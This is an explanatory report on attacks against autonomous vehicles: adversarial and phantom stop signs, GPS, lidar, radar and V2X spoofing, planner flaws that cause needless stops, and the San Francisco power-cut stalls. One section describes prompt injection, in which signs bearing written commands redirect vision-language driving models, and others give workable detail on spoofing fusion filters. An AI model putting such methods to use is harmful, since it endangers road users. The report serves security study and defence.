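| Method | Frames, model known | Whole approach, model known | Frames, other models | Whole approach, other models |
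|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB can also create fake signs. Its estimated chance of success was 87.6 per cent when the attacker knew the model and 64.2 per cent on other models, the latter being about five times its chance of hiding a real sign from those models. Even a crude fake may be enough, since one refinement raised the average success per frame by 22 percentage points but the estimate for a whole approach only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

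Memory would also make phantoms more dangerous, because a stop sign that appears on a billboard for one second could stay in the car's memory until the car has passed the spot. A defence against phantoms has to catch a fake sign every time the car might store it, whereas a defence against hiding needs to work only once.

The formulas behind these estimates treat the stretches as independent, but a sticker that works in one stretch will probably work in the next, under the same light and against the same software. Hiding a sign may therefore be easier than the table suggests. Memory also doesn't explain the differences between the four cars. The one car that did not remember signs was not fooled by any altered stop sign, while the car that was fooled by two of them did remember signs. Its detector apparently never recognised the signs with those two patterns, so it had nothing to remember.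 Wang and colleagues tested no fake signs on the four cars, so the claim that forgery is easier rests on the formulas and the research models. They note that an earlier study by some of the same researchers had tried fake signs on one Tesla model.

The low speed probably also worked against the attacks. If a car can read a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it gets about 13 chances to do so at 5 miles per hour and fewer than three at 25. A pattern with a 90 per cent chance of working in each second would hide the sign for the whole approach 24 per cent of the time at 5 miles per hour and 75 per cent of the time at 25. Speed had the opposite effect in Shen and colleagues' simulation, because the tracking software discarded a sign after enough missed frames and a slow approach allowed more time for that to happen. Whether driving faster helps the attacker therefore depends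 on how the car stores and discards signs, which outsiders usually do not know.

A stored map is another kind of memory. Waymo's map includes stop signs, so a taxi could know about one that its cameras had missed. The map gives less protection against fake signs, because the taxi must also obey temporary signs that are not on the map, such as a road worker's stop board.

### Signs that give orders

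Unlike stickers, which exploit a model's mistakes, a newer attack exploits its ability to read. Some researchers now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, to drive vehicles. They hope these models can reason about rare situations that have little training data. But a model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions it finds in a picture, a weakness known as prompt injection.

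In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading signs with written commands into a vehicle's view. Their method searches for effective wording, collects it in a dictionary, and uses that to guide a second AI model that produces the signs. They tested it on emergency drone landings, aerial object tracking, autonomous driving and a real robotic vehicle, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks. It succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about driving scenes.

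The small-vehicle test shows that the attack survives printing, lighting and a real camera. It also provides some evidence that the attack can affect a whole vehicle, since the model's answer directed a moving machine. A written command that works on one model may also work on others, because any model that reads English can read the same words, whereas a sticker pattern depends on the details of one model.

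These results don't show that a robotaxi on the road today would obey such a sign. DriveLM tests a model's answers, not a car in traffic, and the small vehicle did not run a taxi company's software. In a commercial car, a language model might give advice on an unusual scene while other software chooses the path. Waymo's separate on-board check, for example, should reject a path through a red light regardless of any sign. The check would be less useful against a sign that sends the car down the wrong street, because the turn would be legal.

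Car designers also cannot tell the model to ignore text, because a driverless car has to follow written commands such as "Road closed" and "Use left lane" at road works. The model needs a way to determine who put up a sign. Human drivers judge this by the sign's shape, its position and the cones around it, all of which a determined forger can copy. But passers-by can notice and report a forged sign in plain English more easily than a computed pattern.

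The evidence on these systems is still new. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues ended their search more than a year before CHAI appeared, so the 21 papers they reviewed do not cover written commands.

### A test that would settle the question

The most useful test would put a complete driverless car, running the software it uses in service, on a closed track and measure where it stops. The car would approach at 25 to 35 miles per hour, the usual limits on American roads with stop signs. The testers would design the altered signs without access to the car's model, as a real attacker would have to. They would also need to include:

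- stop signs with random stickers of the same size, to show whether the computed pattern makes any difference;
- fake signs, including one that appears on a screen for only a second;
- written commands, both lawful and unlawful;
- runs with and without the real sign in the stored map.

For each run, the testers would record what the software detected and what the car did. If the software misses the sign but the car still stops at the line, the attack has defeated only the sign reader. If the car crosses the line, or brakes for a sign that isn't there, the attack has affected the whole vehicle.

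The number of runs matters as much as the design. If an attack fails in all n runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the 95 per cent confidence level. Wang and colleagues made three runs with each sign, so a sign that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 63 per cent. Thirty failures in a row would lower the limit to about 10 per cent, and 300 to about 1 per cent. Their 28 failed combinations of sign and car are good evidence that such attacks rarely carry over, but one of the signs could still work fairly often on one of the cars.

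Wang and colleagues say they stopped at three runs because testing all the signs took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed over many more runs. Testing only two or three promising signs could allow more runs in the same afternoon.

Testing whole vehicles is also expensive. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at $250,000 and suggest doing most of the work in simulation. To compare simulation with real driving, they filmed a stop sign altered by the ShapeShifter attack on 20 real drives. The detector's results on those drives had an average correlation of 0.75 with its results in the simulator. That is good enough for choosing which signs to test on a track, but the simulator would have to run a company's own software to show how its robotaxis would behave.

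## Can false satellite, laser and radio signals mislead a car?

False signals, unlike stickers and false lane lines, leave nothing on the street, and people nearby cannot see or hear them. Researchers have found ways to falsify the satellite signals, lidar and radar echoes and V2X messages that a driverless car receives. Whether the car then drives wrongly depends largely on how its software combines the false signals with the true ones.

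### How fusion weighs a satellite position

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that are stronger than the real ones, and the receiver locks onto them and computes the position the spoofer has chosen. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016.

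Driverless cars have some protection because they also use lidar and motion sensors to work out their position. Most designs combine these sources with a Kalman filter, a method that 14 of 18 papers on the subject used at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter keeps an estimate x of the car's position and a variance P, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Each new reading z comes with a stated variance R. For sideways position alone, the filter updates its estimate like this:

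K = P / (P + R)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P

K is the fraction of the gap that the estimate moves towards the reading. It is large when the current estimate is uncertain or the reading's stated error is small. Before using a reading, the filter also checks whether it is an outlier, and typically rejects it if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

Honest readings should exceed this limit only about 5 per cent of the time.

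An example with invented figures shows how an attacker can get past the check. Suppose the lidar is matching the map well, so the estimate has an error of 5 centimetres (P = 0.0025), and the satellite receiver reports an error of 10 centimetres (R = 0.01). A false position half a metre to the side scores 0.25 / 0.0125 = 20, and the filter rejects it. The largest shift that would pass, about 22 centimetres, would move the estimate by only 4 centimetres. Five good lidar readings over the next second would then reduce that error to less than 1 centimetre.

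Now suppose the lidar has trouble matching the street to the map, and the estimate's error has grown to 30 centimetres (P = 0.09). The same false position scores only 2.5 and passes. K is 0.9, so the estimate moves 45 centimetres towards the false position, and P falls to 0.009. The estimate is now wrong, but its calculated error is small. When the lidar recovers, its correct reading scores 0.45² / (0.009 + 0.0025) = 17.6, and the filter rejects it as an outlier. The attacker can then move the false position a little further each second, because the filter is rejecting the lidar readings that would correct the estimate.

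### A slow drift on recorded drives

Shen, Won and colleagues found this "take-over effect" in the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo. They searched each ten-second window of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, for the false satellite positions that would move the car's estimated position furthest. In 76 per cent of the windows, no sequence of false positions moved the estimate by the 90 centimetres needed to take a car off a local road. In 14 per cent, the estimate could move more than 2 metres. On an artificial drive with noise-free sensors, it never moved more than 7.6 centimetres. The weakness therefore came from ordinary sensor noise and matching errors, which made the lidar position and the filter's own estimate less certain.

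An attacker cannot observe those uncertainties from another vehicle, so the team's attack has two stages. First, the attacker follows the car and applies a small, constant sideways shift until the car visibly drifts in its lane, a sign that the filter has become vulnerable. The attacker then increases the shift every second. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist, so it moves in the opposite direction to the shift.

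The table gives the share of starting points on the Sunnyvale drive from which each method succeeded within two minutes.

| Method | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Constant shift only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing shift only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Constant shift, then growing shift | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Across six recorded drives, the two-stage attack took the car off the road at least 97 per cent of the time and into the oncoming lane 91.3 per cent of the time, usually in about half a minute. Those rates use the best settings for each drive, found by trying many combinations on that drive. When the team chose the settings using other drives, as a real attacker would have to, the rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent.

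The team did not attack a real self-driving car, citing cost and the legal limits on satellite spoofing. It ran the complete Apollo software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one test and a stop sign in another. On the street, the attacker would have to stay near the target and measure its position to within centimetres, although the off-road attack still succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time when the team tripled the expected measurement error. Apollo's was the only fusion software of commercial quality that the team could obtain, so the results do not show whether Waymo's cars have the same weakness.

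The attack works partly because Apollo relied entirely on localization for lane position. Its perception software detected obstacles but did not check whether the car was still in its lane. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) added that check in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. This is the camera-based defence mentioned earlier, which caught every attack on recorded drives. The defence needs lane lines, which many junctions lack. But an attacker cannot choose where the filter will become vulnerable, and only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without lines.

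When the defence detects an attack, it stops the car in its lane. While the car slows down, the software gives less weight to whichever source, camera or fused position, would move the car further sideways. The team tested this on a driverless chassis the size of a real vehicle, which stopped in the middle of the lane. When the team repeated the test without the defence, the chassis left the lane and they had to stop it by hand. The defence also worked against an attack on the lane detector alone. The team did not test it against false satellite signals and false lane lines together, because they considered that combination hard to achieve.

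Digitally signing satellite signals would be a more fundamental remedy. It would stop an attacker from inventing signals, but not from recording and replaying real ones, and it would require changes to both satellites and receivers.

### Satellite interference in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the Iran war, satellite positioning malfunctioned in the United Arab Emirates and at least six other countries in the region. Autogo, which operates driverless taxis, had just begun commercial service on Abu Dhabi's Yas Island, with five cars, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches driverless taxi service on Yas Island* (2026). The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026) describes how Autogo said it was coping with the malfunctions.

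Omar Hanif Al Qassim, a director at Autogo's parent company K2, told the newspaper that the cars compare satellite positions with camera and lidar data. If they find an anomaly, he said, "the system automatically discards the false signal" and the remaining sensors keep the position accurate. The article quotes nobody outside the company on this and gives no figures for false positions or errors. A safety officer rode with the reporter but did not touch the steering wheel.

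The claim is plausible for interference that affects a whole region. A sudden jump of kilometres in the receiver's reported position is easy to detect, since the filter in the example rejected a jump of half a metre when the lidar was working well. If jamming leaves the receiver without a position, the car can continue for a while with lidar and motion sensors, but it cannot fall back on satellite positioning if the lidar cannot match the map.

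Coping with such interference does not show that the cars could resist an attacker who follows one of them and shifts its position by half a metre. Autogo is the local operator for Baidu's Apollo Go, according to WAM's *ITC expands commercial operations for autonomous taxis on Yas Island* (2026). Baidu also developed the fusion software in which Shen, Won and colleagues found the take-over effect, but they tested versions from 2020 or earlier, and Baidu may have changed the software since.

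### False and erased lidar returns

A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulse takes to return, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds indicates an object 15 metres away. If an attacker's laser sends a pulse of the same wavelength into the sensor at the moment such an echo would arrive, the lidar records a point at 15 metres too. An attacker who records the lidar's pulses and sends them back can create points only beyond the attacking device, because the copies arrive later than an echo from the device itself. To place a false object closer to the car than the device, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire.

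Erasing an object takes less precision. The attacker fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, and the real echoes disappear among random false points.

Most early experiments used one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that the equipment it used could reliably create at most 200 false points. Object detection software also ignored many crude fakes. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), a team that had this problem in 2019 later claimed a 75 per cent success rate.

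Newer lidar sensors have two features that make attacks harder. Timing randomization varies when the lidar fires, so an attacker cannot predict it. Pulse fingerprinting marks the lidar's own light, apparently through the interval between two pulses, so that the sensor can reject other light. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a study by the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan, pointed out that earlier teams had discussed these features without testing them against an attack. The team presented its results at a security conference in 2024. According to Newswise's summary, *autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, the researchers could place false objects of a chosen shape only on older sensors, but they could still erase objects on newer ones, and hid five real cars.

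Those tests took place at distances of up to 10 metres. Many of the same researchers later built a roadside device that detects a moving car's lidar by its infrared light and keeps a laser aimed at it (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). To test it, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road at up to 60 kilometres per hour, towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device.

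The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour. The miss rates without an attack are 100 per cent minus the detection rates the team reported. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

| Distance to pedestrian | Newer lidar, no attack | Newer lidar, attack | Lidar with fingerprinting, no attack | Lidar with fingerprinting, attack |
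|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

On the first lidar, the attack hid a pedestrian until the car was almost too close to stop. Without the attack, the software would have detected the pedestrian every time. The result for the lidar with fingerprinting is weaker. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. If the pedestrian reappears at 40 metres, the car has about 1.2 seconds to react before it must brake. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in the attack's performance to their device missing some of the lidar's pulses, and think better equipment could fix this. They made only four runs at each speed.

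The team also attacked a small driverless test vehicle running Autoware. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These tests show that lidar attacks can change how a vehicle drives. But the vehicle used an older lidar and detected obstacles by lidar alone, so the team did not test high speed, a newer sensor and a complete driving system together.

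A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but it needs more laser pulses, which could harm people's eyes or reduce the lidar's range. Software cannot easily remove the false points either. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing defences cannot prevent missed pedestrians, because the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. It proposes rebuilding the scene from the full record of the returning light, which contains more information than the points derived from it.

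Lidar attacks can also affect localization. *SLAMSpoof* mainly exploited places where a scan is hard to match, and earlier attacks often failed on city streets, which have many distinctive features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report much more success there, using false points that change over time. As a defence, they propose checking the lidar position against the car's motion sensors, which a laser cannot reach but whose errors build up over time.

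This also matters for satellite spoofing, because accurate lidar positions normally limit the effect of a false satellite position. An attacker who could disturb the lidar might make the car vulnerable to spoofing instead of waiting for a moment when it already is. None of these studies tested the two attacks together.

Radar is vulnerable to similar interference. *SoK*, the 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues, describes transmitters that imitate a radar's waveform to create false objects or make real ones appear in the wrong place. Hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to overwhelm the receiver, which is harder from farther away. Many cars use radar for automatic emergency braking, so a false object could stop an ordinary car as well as a driverless one.

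### Traffic lights and radio messages

Traffic lights can be an easier target than a car's sensors because many junctions are connected by a network. For *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena and colleagues examined the signals of a road agency in Michigan, with the agency's permission. An unencrypted radio network connected nearly 100 junctions, and its equipment still used the manufacturers' default passwords. Once on the network, the team could change the lights on command.

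A separate safety unit at each junction limited the damage. If the controller signals green to conflicting streams of traffic, the unit overrides it and switches the lights to flashing red until a technician resets them. An intruder could hold a road at red or disable a junction, but could not easily give conflicting streams a green light at once. A driverless car that reads the lights with its cameras would face the same false red as other traffic. The study is twelve years old and covers one agency, so it is weak evidence of how many cities still have such networks.

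Later traffic signal systems use V2X messages to set the lights, and an attacker can mislead these systems without breaking into them. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied I-SIG, a system developed with support from the US Department of Transportation. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and I-SIG uses this data to plan the green phases so as to reduce total delay. The team found that a single vehicle could disrupt the plan by sending false data about itself.

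The attack could be especially effective while few cars have V2X radios, because I-SIG then has to estimate how many vehicles without them are waiting. If one connected car falsely reports that it has stopped far from the junction, the software estimates that a queue of cars without radios fills the space ahead of it. It gives green time to this nonexistent queue while real drivers wait elsewhere. In one simulated attack, about a fifth of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

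Digital signatures would not have prevented this. In a V2X system, an authority issues certificates to approved radio units, which sign their messages. As with signed map updates, a valid signature proves who sent the message, not that it is true. The message may be false deliberately or by mistake. For example, a car whose satellite receiver has accepted a false position could broadcast that position with a valid signature. The authority can revoke the certificate of a unit that sends false data, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

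The receiver therefore needs evidence that a message is true. A roadside camera could check whether a reported queue exists, and a car's own camera can check a message that a light is green. For messages the car cannot check, one cautious rule would be to let them slow the car down but never permit it to go. A false message could then delay the car but not send it through a red light.

### How an error passes from one stage to the next

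Zhang and colleagues drew diagrams of how sensor attacks lead from a false reading to a change in driving. Each step is an error in one part of the system, and each link has a condition that must hold for the error to continue. For satellite spoofing, the false position must outweigh the other data when the car combines its sensor readings. The car then computes the wrong position for itself. Planning produces a path that would be right if the car were at that position, and control follows the path off the road, though neither has to malfunction.

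An attack that erases an object from lidar data has to meet stricter conditions. The lidar error must outweigh the other sensors' readings when the car combines its sensor data, the missing object must be close to the car, and the attack must work reliably from frame to frame. For Zhang and colleagues, a highly continuous attack must succeed in at least 90 per cent of frames. In the 2025 road test, the attack on the first lidar met that standard down to 20 metres. The attack on the lidar with fingerprinting fell below it at 40 metres, where the car still had room to stop.

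A false object can mislead a car even if it appears in only some frames, because object tracking may fill the gaps between those frames, as it did for real stop signs.

These diagrams show how attacks could lead to harm, but not how often attacks succeed. Two experts drew each diagram by hand from published work. The review left out end-to-end driving models, so it is less informative about Wayve's software and the learned model that Waymo now uses.

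### Does another source remove a weakness or add one?

Each new source gives an attacker another target, but it can also reduce the influence of the others. If several independent readings have stated variances R₁ to Rₙ, the most accurate weighted average gives reading i the weight

wᵢ = (1/Rᵢ) / (1/R₁ + … + 1/Rₙ).

A false shift of d in that reading moves the result by wᵢd. With two equally certain sources, a 1-metre shift in one moves the result by 50 centimetres, and with four, by 25 centimetres. The protection is weaker if the false source's stated error is very small, or if rain or an old map makes the stated errors of the others large.

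How well engineers tune the fusion matters as much as the number of sources. Shen, Won and colleagues also tested two fusion programs for general robotics, whose errors exceeded a metre even without an attack. In the off-road test, attacks using random false positions succeeded against these programs from over 95 per cent of starting points, compared with 3.7 per cent for Apollo. Even so, a patient attacker could still mislead Apollo.

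Using the middle value of three position estimates instead of their average would limit how far a single false source could shift the result. If the two genuine sources put the car at 0 and 10 centimetres from the lane centre, the middle value must lie between them, whatever the third value is. But if the genuine sources are 60 centimetres apart, the attacker can move the result to any point in that gap. The middle value would also be somewhat less accurate in normal driving, because it ignores differences in quality between the sources.

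The software needs a rule for how many sensors must detect an obstacle before the car brakes. The table assumes that the attacker can mislead only one sensor and that the others work correctly.

| Rule | False object added | Real object erased |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two sensors detects it | Car brakes for nothing | Car brakes correctly |
| Brake only if both of two sensors detect it | Car ignores it | Car fails to brake |
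| Brake if at least two of three sensors detect it | Car ignores it | Car brakes correctly |

With two sensors, the designer can protect the car against false objects or erased ones, but not both. A third sensor solves this problem by allowing a majority vote, which is a good reason to put cameras, lidar and radar on the same car. Real software weighs confidence instead of counting votes, but its designer faces the same choice. If darkness or fog disables the camera, the car has only two working sensors, and the problem returns.

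Extra sources help less when they depend on one another. The review by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack in which false satellite positions distort the lidar's picture of the surroundings. The car moves during each lidar scan, so the software uses the car's estimated movement to line up the points. If that estimate comes partly from a false satellite signal, the lidar data are wrong even though nobody has aimed a laser at the sensor. A program that compared the two sources could then find that they agree when both are wrong. The review also covers attacks on motion sensors with sound and electromagnetic interference, so those sensors are not completely safe either.

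On this evidence, a car is safer with several kinds of sensor than with one, provided its software keeps at least one check separate from the sensor fusion. The lane detector of Shen, Luo and colleagues worked well because Apollo's localization did not already use it. If engineers had fed the lane lines into the fusion filter to improve its everyday accuracy, the attacker's false position might have made the filter reject them along with the lidar data.

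## Is stopping a safe response?

Several attacks in earlier sections, such as the widened lane in a stored map and the false laser returns, ended with a stopped car. Stopping can also cause serious harm. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's taxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and a few of the cars delayed an ambulance and fire crews.

### Why a car stops when it is unsure

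A driverless car that cannot tell whether the way is clear has to choose between driving on and stopping. In simplified form, it should stop if

p × H > D,

where p is the chance that driving on causes a collision, H is the harm a collision would do, and D is the harm of stopping. Suppose the designers count a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a stop. The car should then stop whenever it puts the chance of a collision above 1 in 10,000. Real software may never calculate this, but any cautious rule has a similar effect, and someone who wants to halt the car needs to create only a little doubt. In the earlier example of a car that drove on only when its map and sensors agreed, the car halted at about one place in nine.

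The harm of stopping also varies, which a fixed rule doesn't account for. If a stop in front of a fire station does ten times the usual harm, the car should accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 before stopping there.

Companies have commercial reasons to err towards stopping. Wan, Shen and colleagues point out in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) that one fatal crash can bring lawsuits and shut down a business, whether or not the software was mainly to blame. Much of the harm from a needless stop falls on the people stuck behind the car. In January 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco junction just before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff came to move it. A company spokesman told Fortune (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023) that the cars stop for safety reasons and that such events were infrequent for the distance they drove.

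### Harmless objects that stop a car

Wan and colleagues looked for objects that should not stop a car but do. They wrote a program, PlanFuzz, to test whether the planning software of Baidu's Apollo and of Autoware would stop a car when it was safe to drive. The hard part was defining "safe" in a form that a program could check, so they wrote separate conditions for eight driving situations. When a car is following a lane, for example, stationary objects entirely outside the lane should not stop it.

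PlanFuzz places boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other vehicles around the car in ways that meet these conditions. It runs the planner, measures how close each arrangement came to making it give up, and varies the closest ones until one succeeds. The planner receives the true position of every object, so sensor errors cannot cause a needless stop.

The team found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from making a lane change its route required, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing program found none of them in 24 hours.

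The simplest flaw involves the gap that a planner keeps between the car and nearby objects. If an object stands at each edge of a lane of width W, and the planner keeps a gap b from each, it treats the lane as blocked when

W − 2b < w,

where w is the width of the car. Apollo used a gap of 0.4 metres and a car width of 2.11 metres. In a narrow city lane of 2.7 metres, that leaves 1.9 metres, so the planner considered an empty lane too narrow to drive through. Autoware's gap was 1.2 metres, which could block lanes up to 4.35 metres wide. In a simulator, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes at the roadside and was still there half an hour later.

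A real-world check gave the same result, though Autoware did not control the car. A person drove a car with lidar along a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin. When the team ran Autoware on the recorded data, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

Another flaw affected junctions with stop signs, where Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first. It checked for them up to 5 metres from the middle of a lane, so it counted bicycles parked beside the road. In the simulator, it waited for them at an empty junction.

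Only one of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from cautious settings or rules, which are harder to correct because a smaller gap might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest making the gap depend on speed, so that a car could slow down and pass closer to the boxes instead of stopping. They did not build or test this.

The results apply to open-source planners with hand-written rules, in versions several years old. Waymo's learned model may not use fixed gaps, but Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The taxi's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect a planning fault, though Waymo had published no cause. The car requested help from remote staff twice, which made things worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

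### Cones and eggs

People can also stop a driverless car by blocking it openly. In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped and didn't move until someone took the cone away, whereas a human driver would have got out and removed it. The group opposed a planned expansion of driverless taxi services, and Waymo called the protests vandalism.

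In Denver, police link one man to about 30 attacks on Waymo cars since the company began driverless service there in September 2026. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he stops his Toyota in front of a taxi, surrounds the taxi with traffic cones and throws eggs at it. Sometimes he leaves it boxed in. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, at least one taxi was carrying a passenger, who said he felt safe.

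Waymo reported seven of the incidents and asked for criminal charges. A deputy district attorney called them a civil matter, and a spokesman for the office said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* reports that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks those costs probably amount to criminal mischief. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the prosecutors later began collecting evidence of damage and in early December were still deciding whether the man had committed a crime.

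San Francisco prosecutors did charge a man with vandalism in 2025. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that he allegedly dived onto one taxi's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, then damaged tyres, mirrors and a windscreen on others. In both cities the prosecutors looked at damage to the car, so a person who only puts cones around a taxi may face little legal risk.

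These attacks require no knowledge of the software. Better sensors would not prevent them, because the car should stop for a real obstacle. But each attack stops only one taxi, and the attacker has to be there, in view of its cameras.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to fail around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it should go, and waits until they answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

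Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still off.

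Fortune (2025) reports that one resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. The city's complaint line received 20 reports of Waymo cars obstructing traffic that evening. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a bus passenger who waited almost 15 minutes to cross one junction because a Waymo car was in the way.

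Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. At a hearing in January 2026, a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and Waymo included it in the filing three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't go on without outside help. The cars made 1,593 such stops, about two per car. A summary by the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, mistakenly reports these as more than 1,500 stalled taxis.

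In more than 96 per cent of cases the car later drove on by itself, so people had to move at most 63 by hand. City officials gave the same number, "at least 63", at a hearing on 2 March. Waymo points out that these include cars parked out of the way, and that not all the long stops were at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The total therefore overstates how often the request system failed, but nobody outside Waymo can tell by how much.

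The most serious harm was to emergency services. At least three Waymo cars obstructed them, according to the SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing.

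At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although Waymo had published the worldwide number of each two weeks earlier.

### When many cars ask at once

Remote staff who can answer one car quickly may take much longer when many cars send requests at once. As an invented example, suppose a city has 800 driverless taxis and 10 remote staff, and each answer takes half a minute. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute. A car that asks on a quiet day waits half a minute, but if all 800 ask at once, the last one waits 40 minutes.

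The cars do not need to ask at exactly the same time for this to happen. Suppose each moving car asks r times a minute on average, the fleet has N cars, and the staff can answer C requests a minute. While a car waits, it cannot send a new request, so the number of waiting cars grows until the rest send only as many requests as the staff can answer. This gives

waiting cars = N − C/r, if N × r is greater than C.

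| Requests per hour from each moving car | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 | half a minute |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 600 | 30 minutes |

At one request an hour, the staff are busy two thirds of the time and almost nobody waits. Cars start to back up at 1.5 requests an hour, when the staff reach their limit, and at three, half the fleet is standing still. A company could therefore get through several small power cuts without trouble and conclude that its system works. Events in San Francisco may have followed this pattern, since the cars drove normally for hours before the backlog formed, but Waymo did not explain in its filing why requests rose at about 5 p.m.

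Real conditions would be worse than the example in one respect, because a waiting taxi blocks other taxis, which may then need help themselves. Photographs from San Francisco showed this happening. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that clearing such a jam could mean moving certain cars first. Remote staff may find that difficult if their system treats each car separately, because the first car in the queue for help may not be the one blocking the rest.

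Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark an area as having no power so that cars there need to ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such cases, as Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and now ranks problems by urgency.

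In the example, halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff, and it is probably cheaper. It also works immediately, while extra staff would have to be on duty before the power failed. But the new message is one more outside input that reaches many cars at once. Waymo describes it as context for the car's decisions. As long as the car still uses its cameras to tell whether a particular light is working, a false message should do little harm.

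The power cut was an accident, but anything else that made hundreds of cars request help at once could overload the staff in the same way. A false entry in a shared map might do so, since every car that reached the spot would need help with the same problem.

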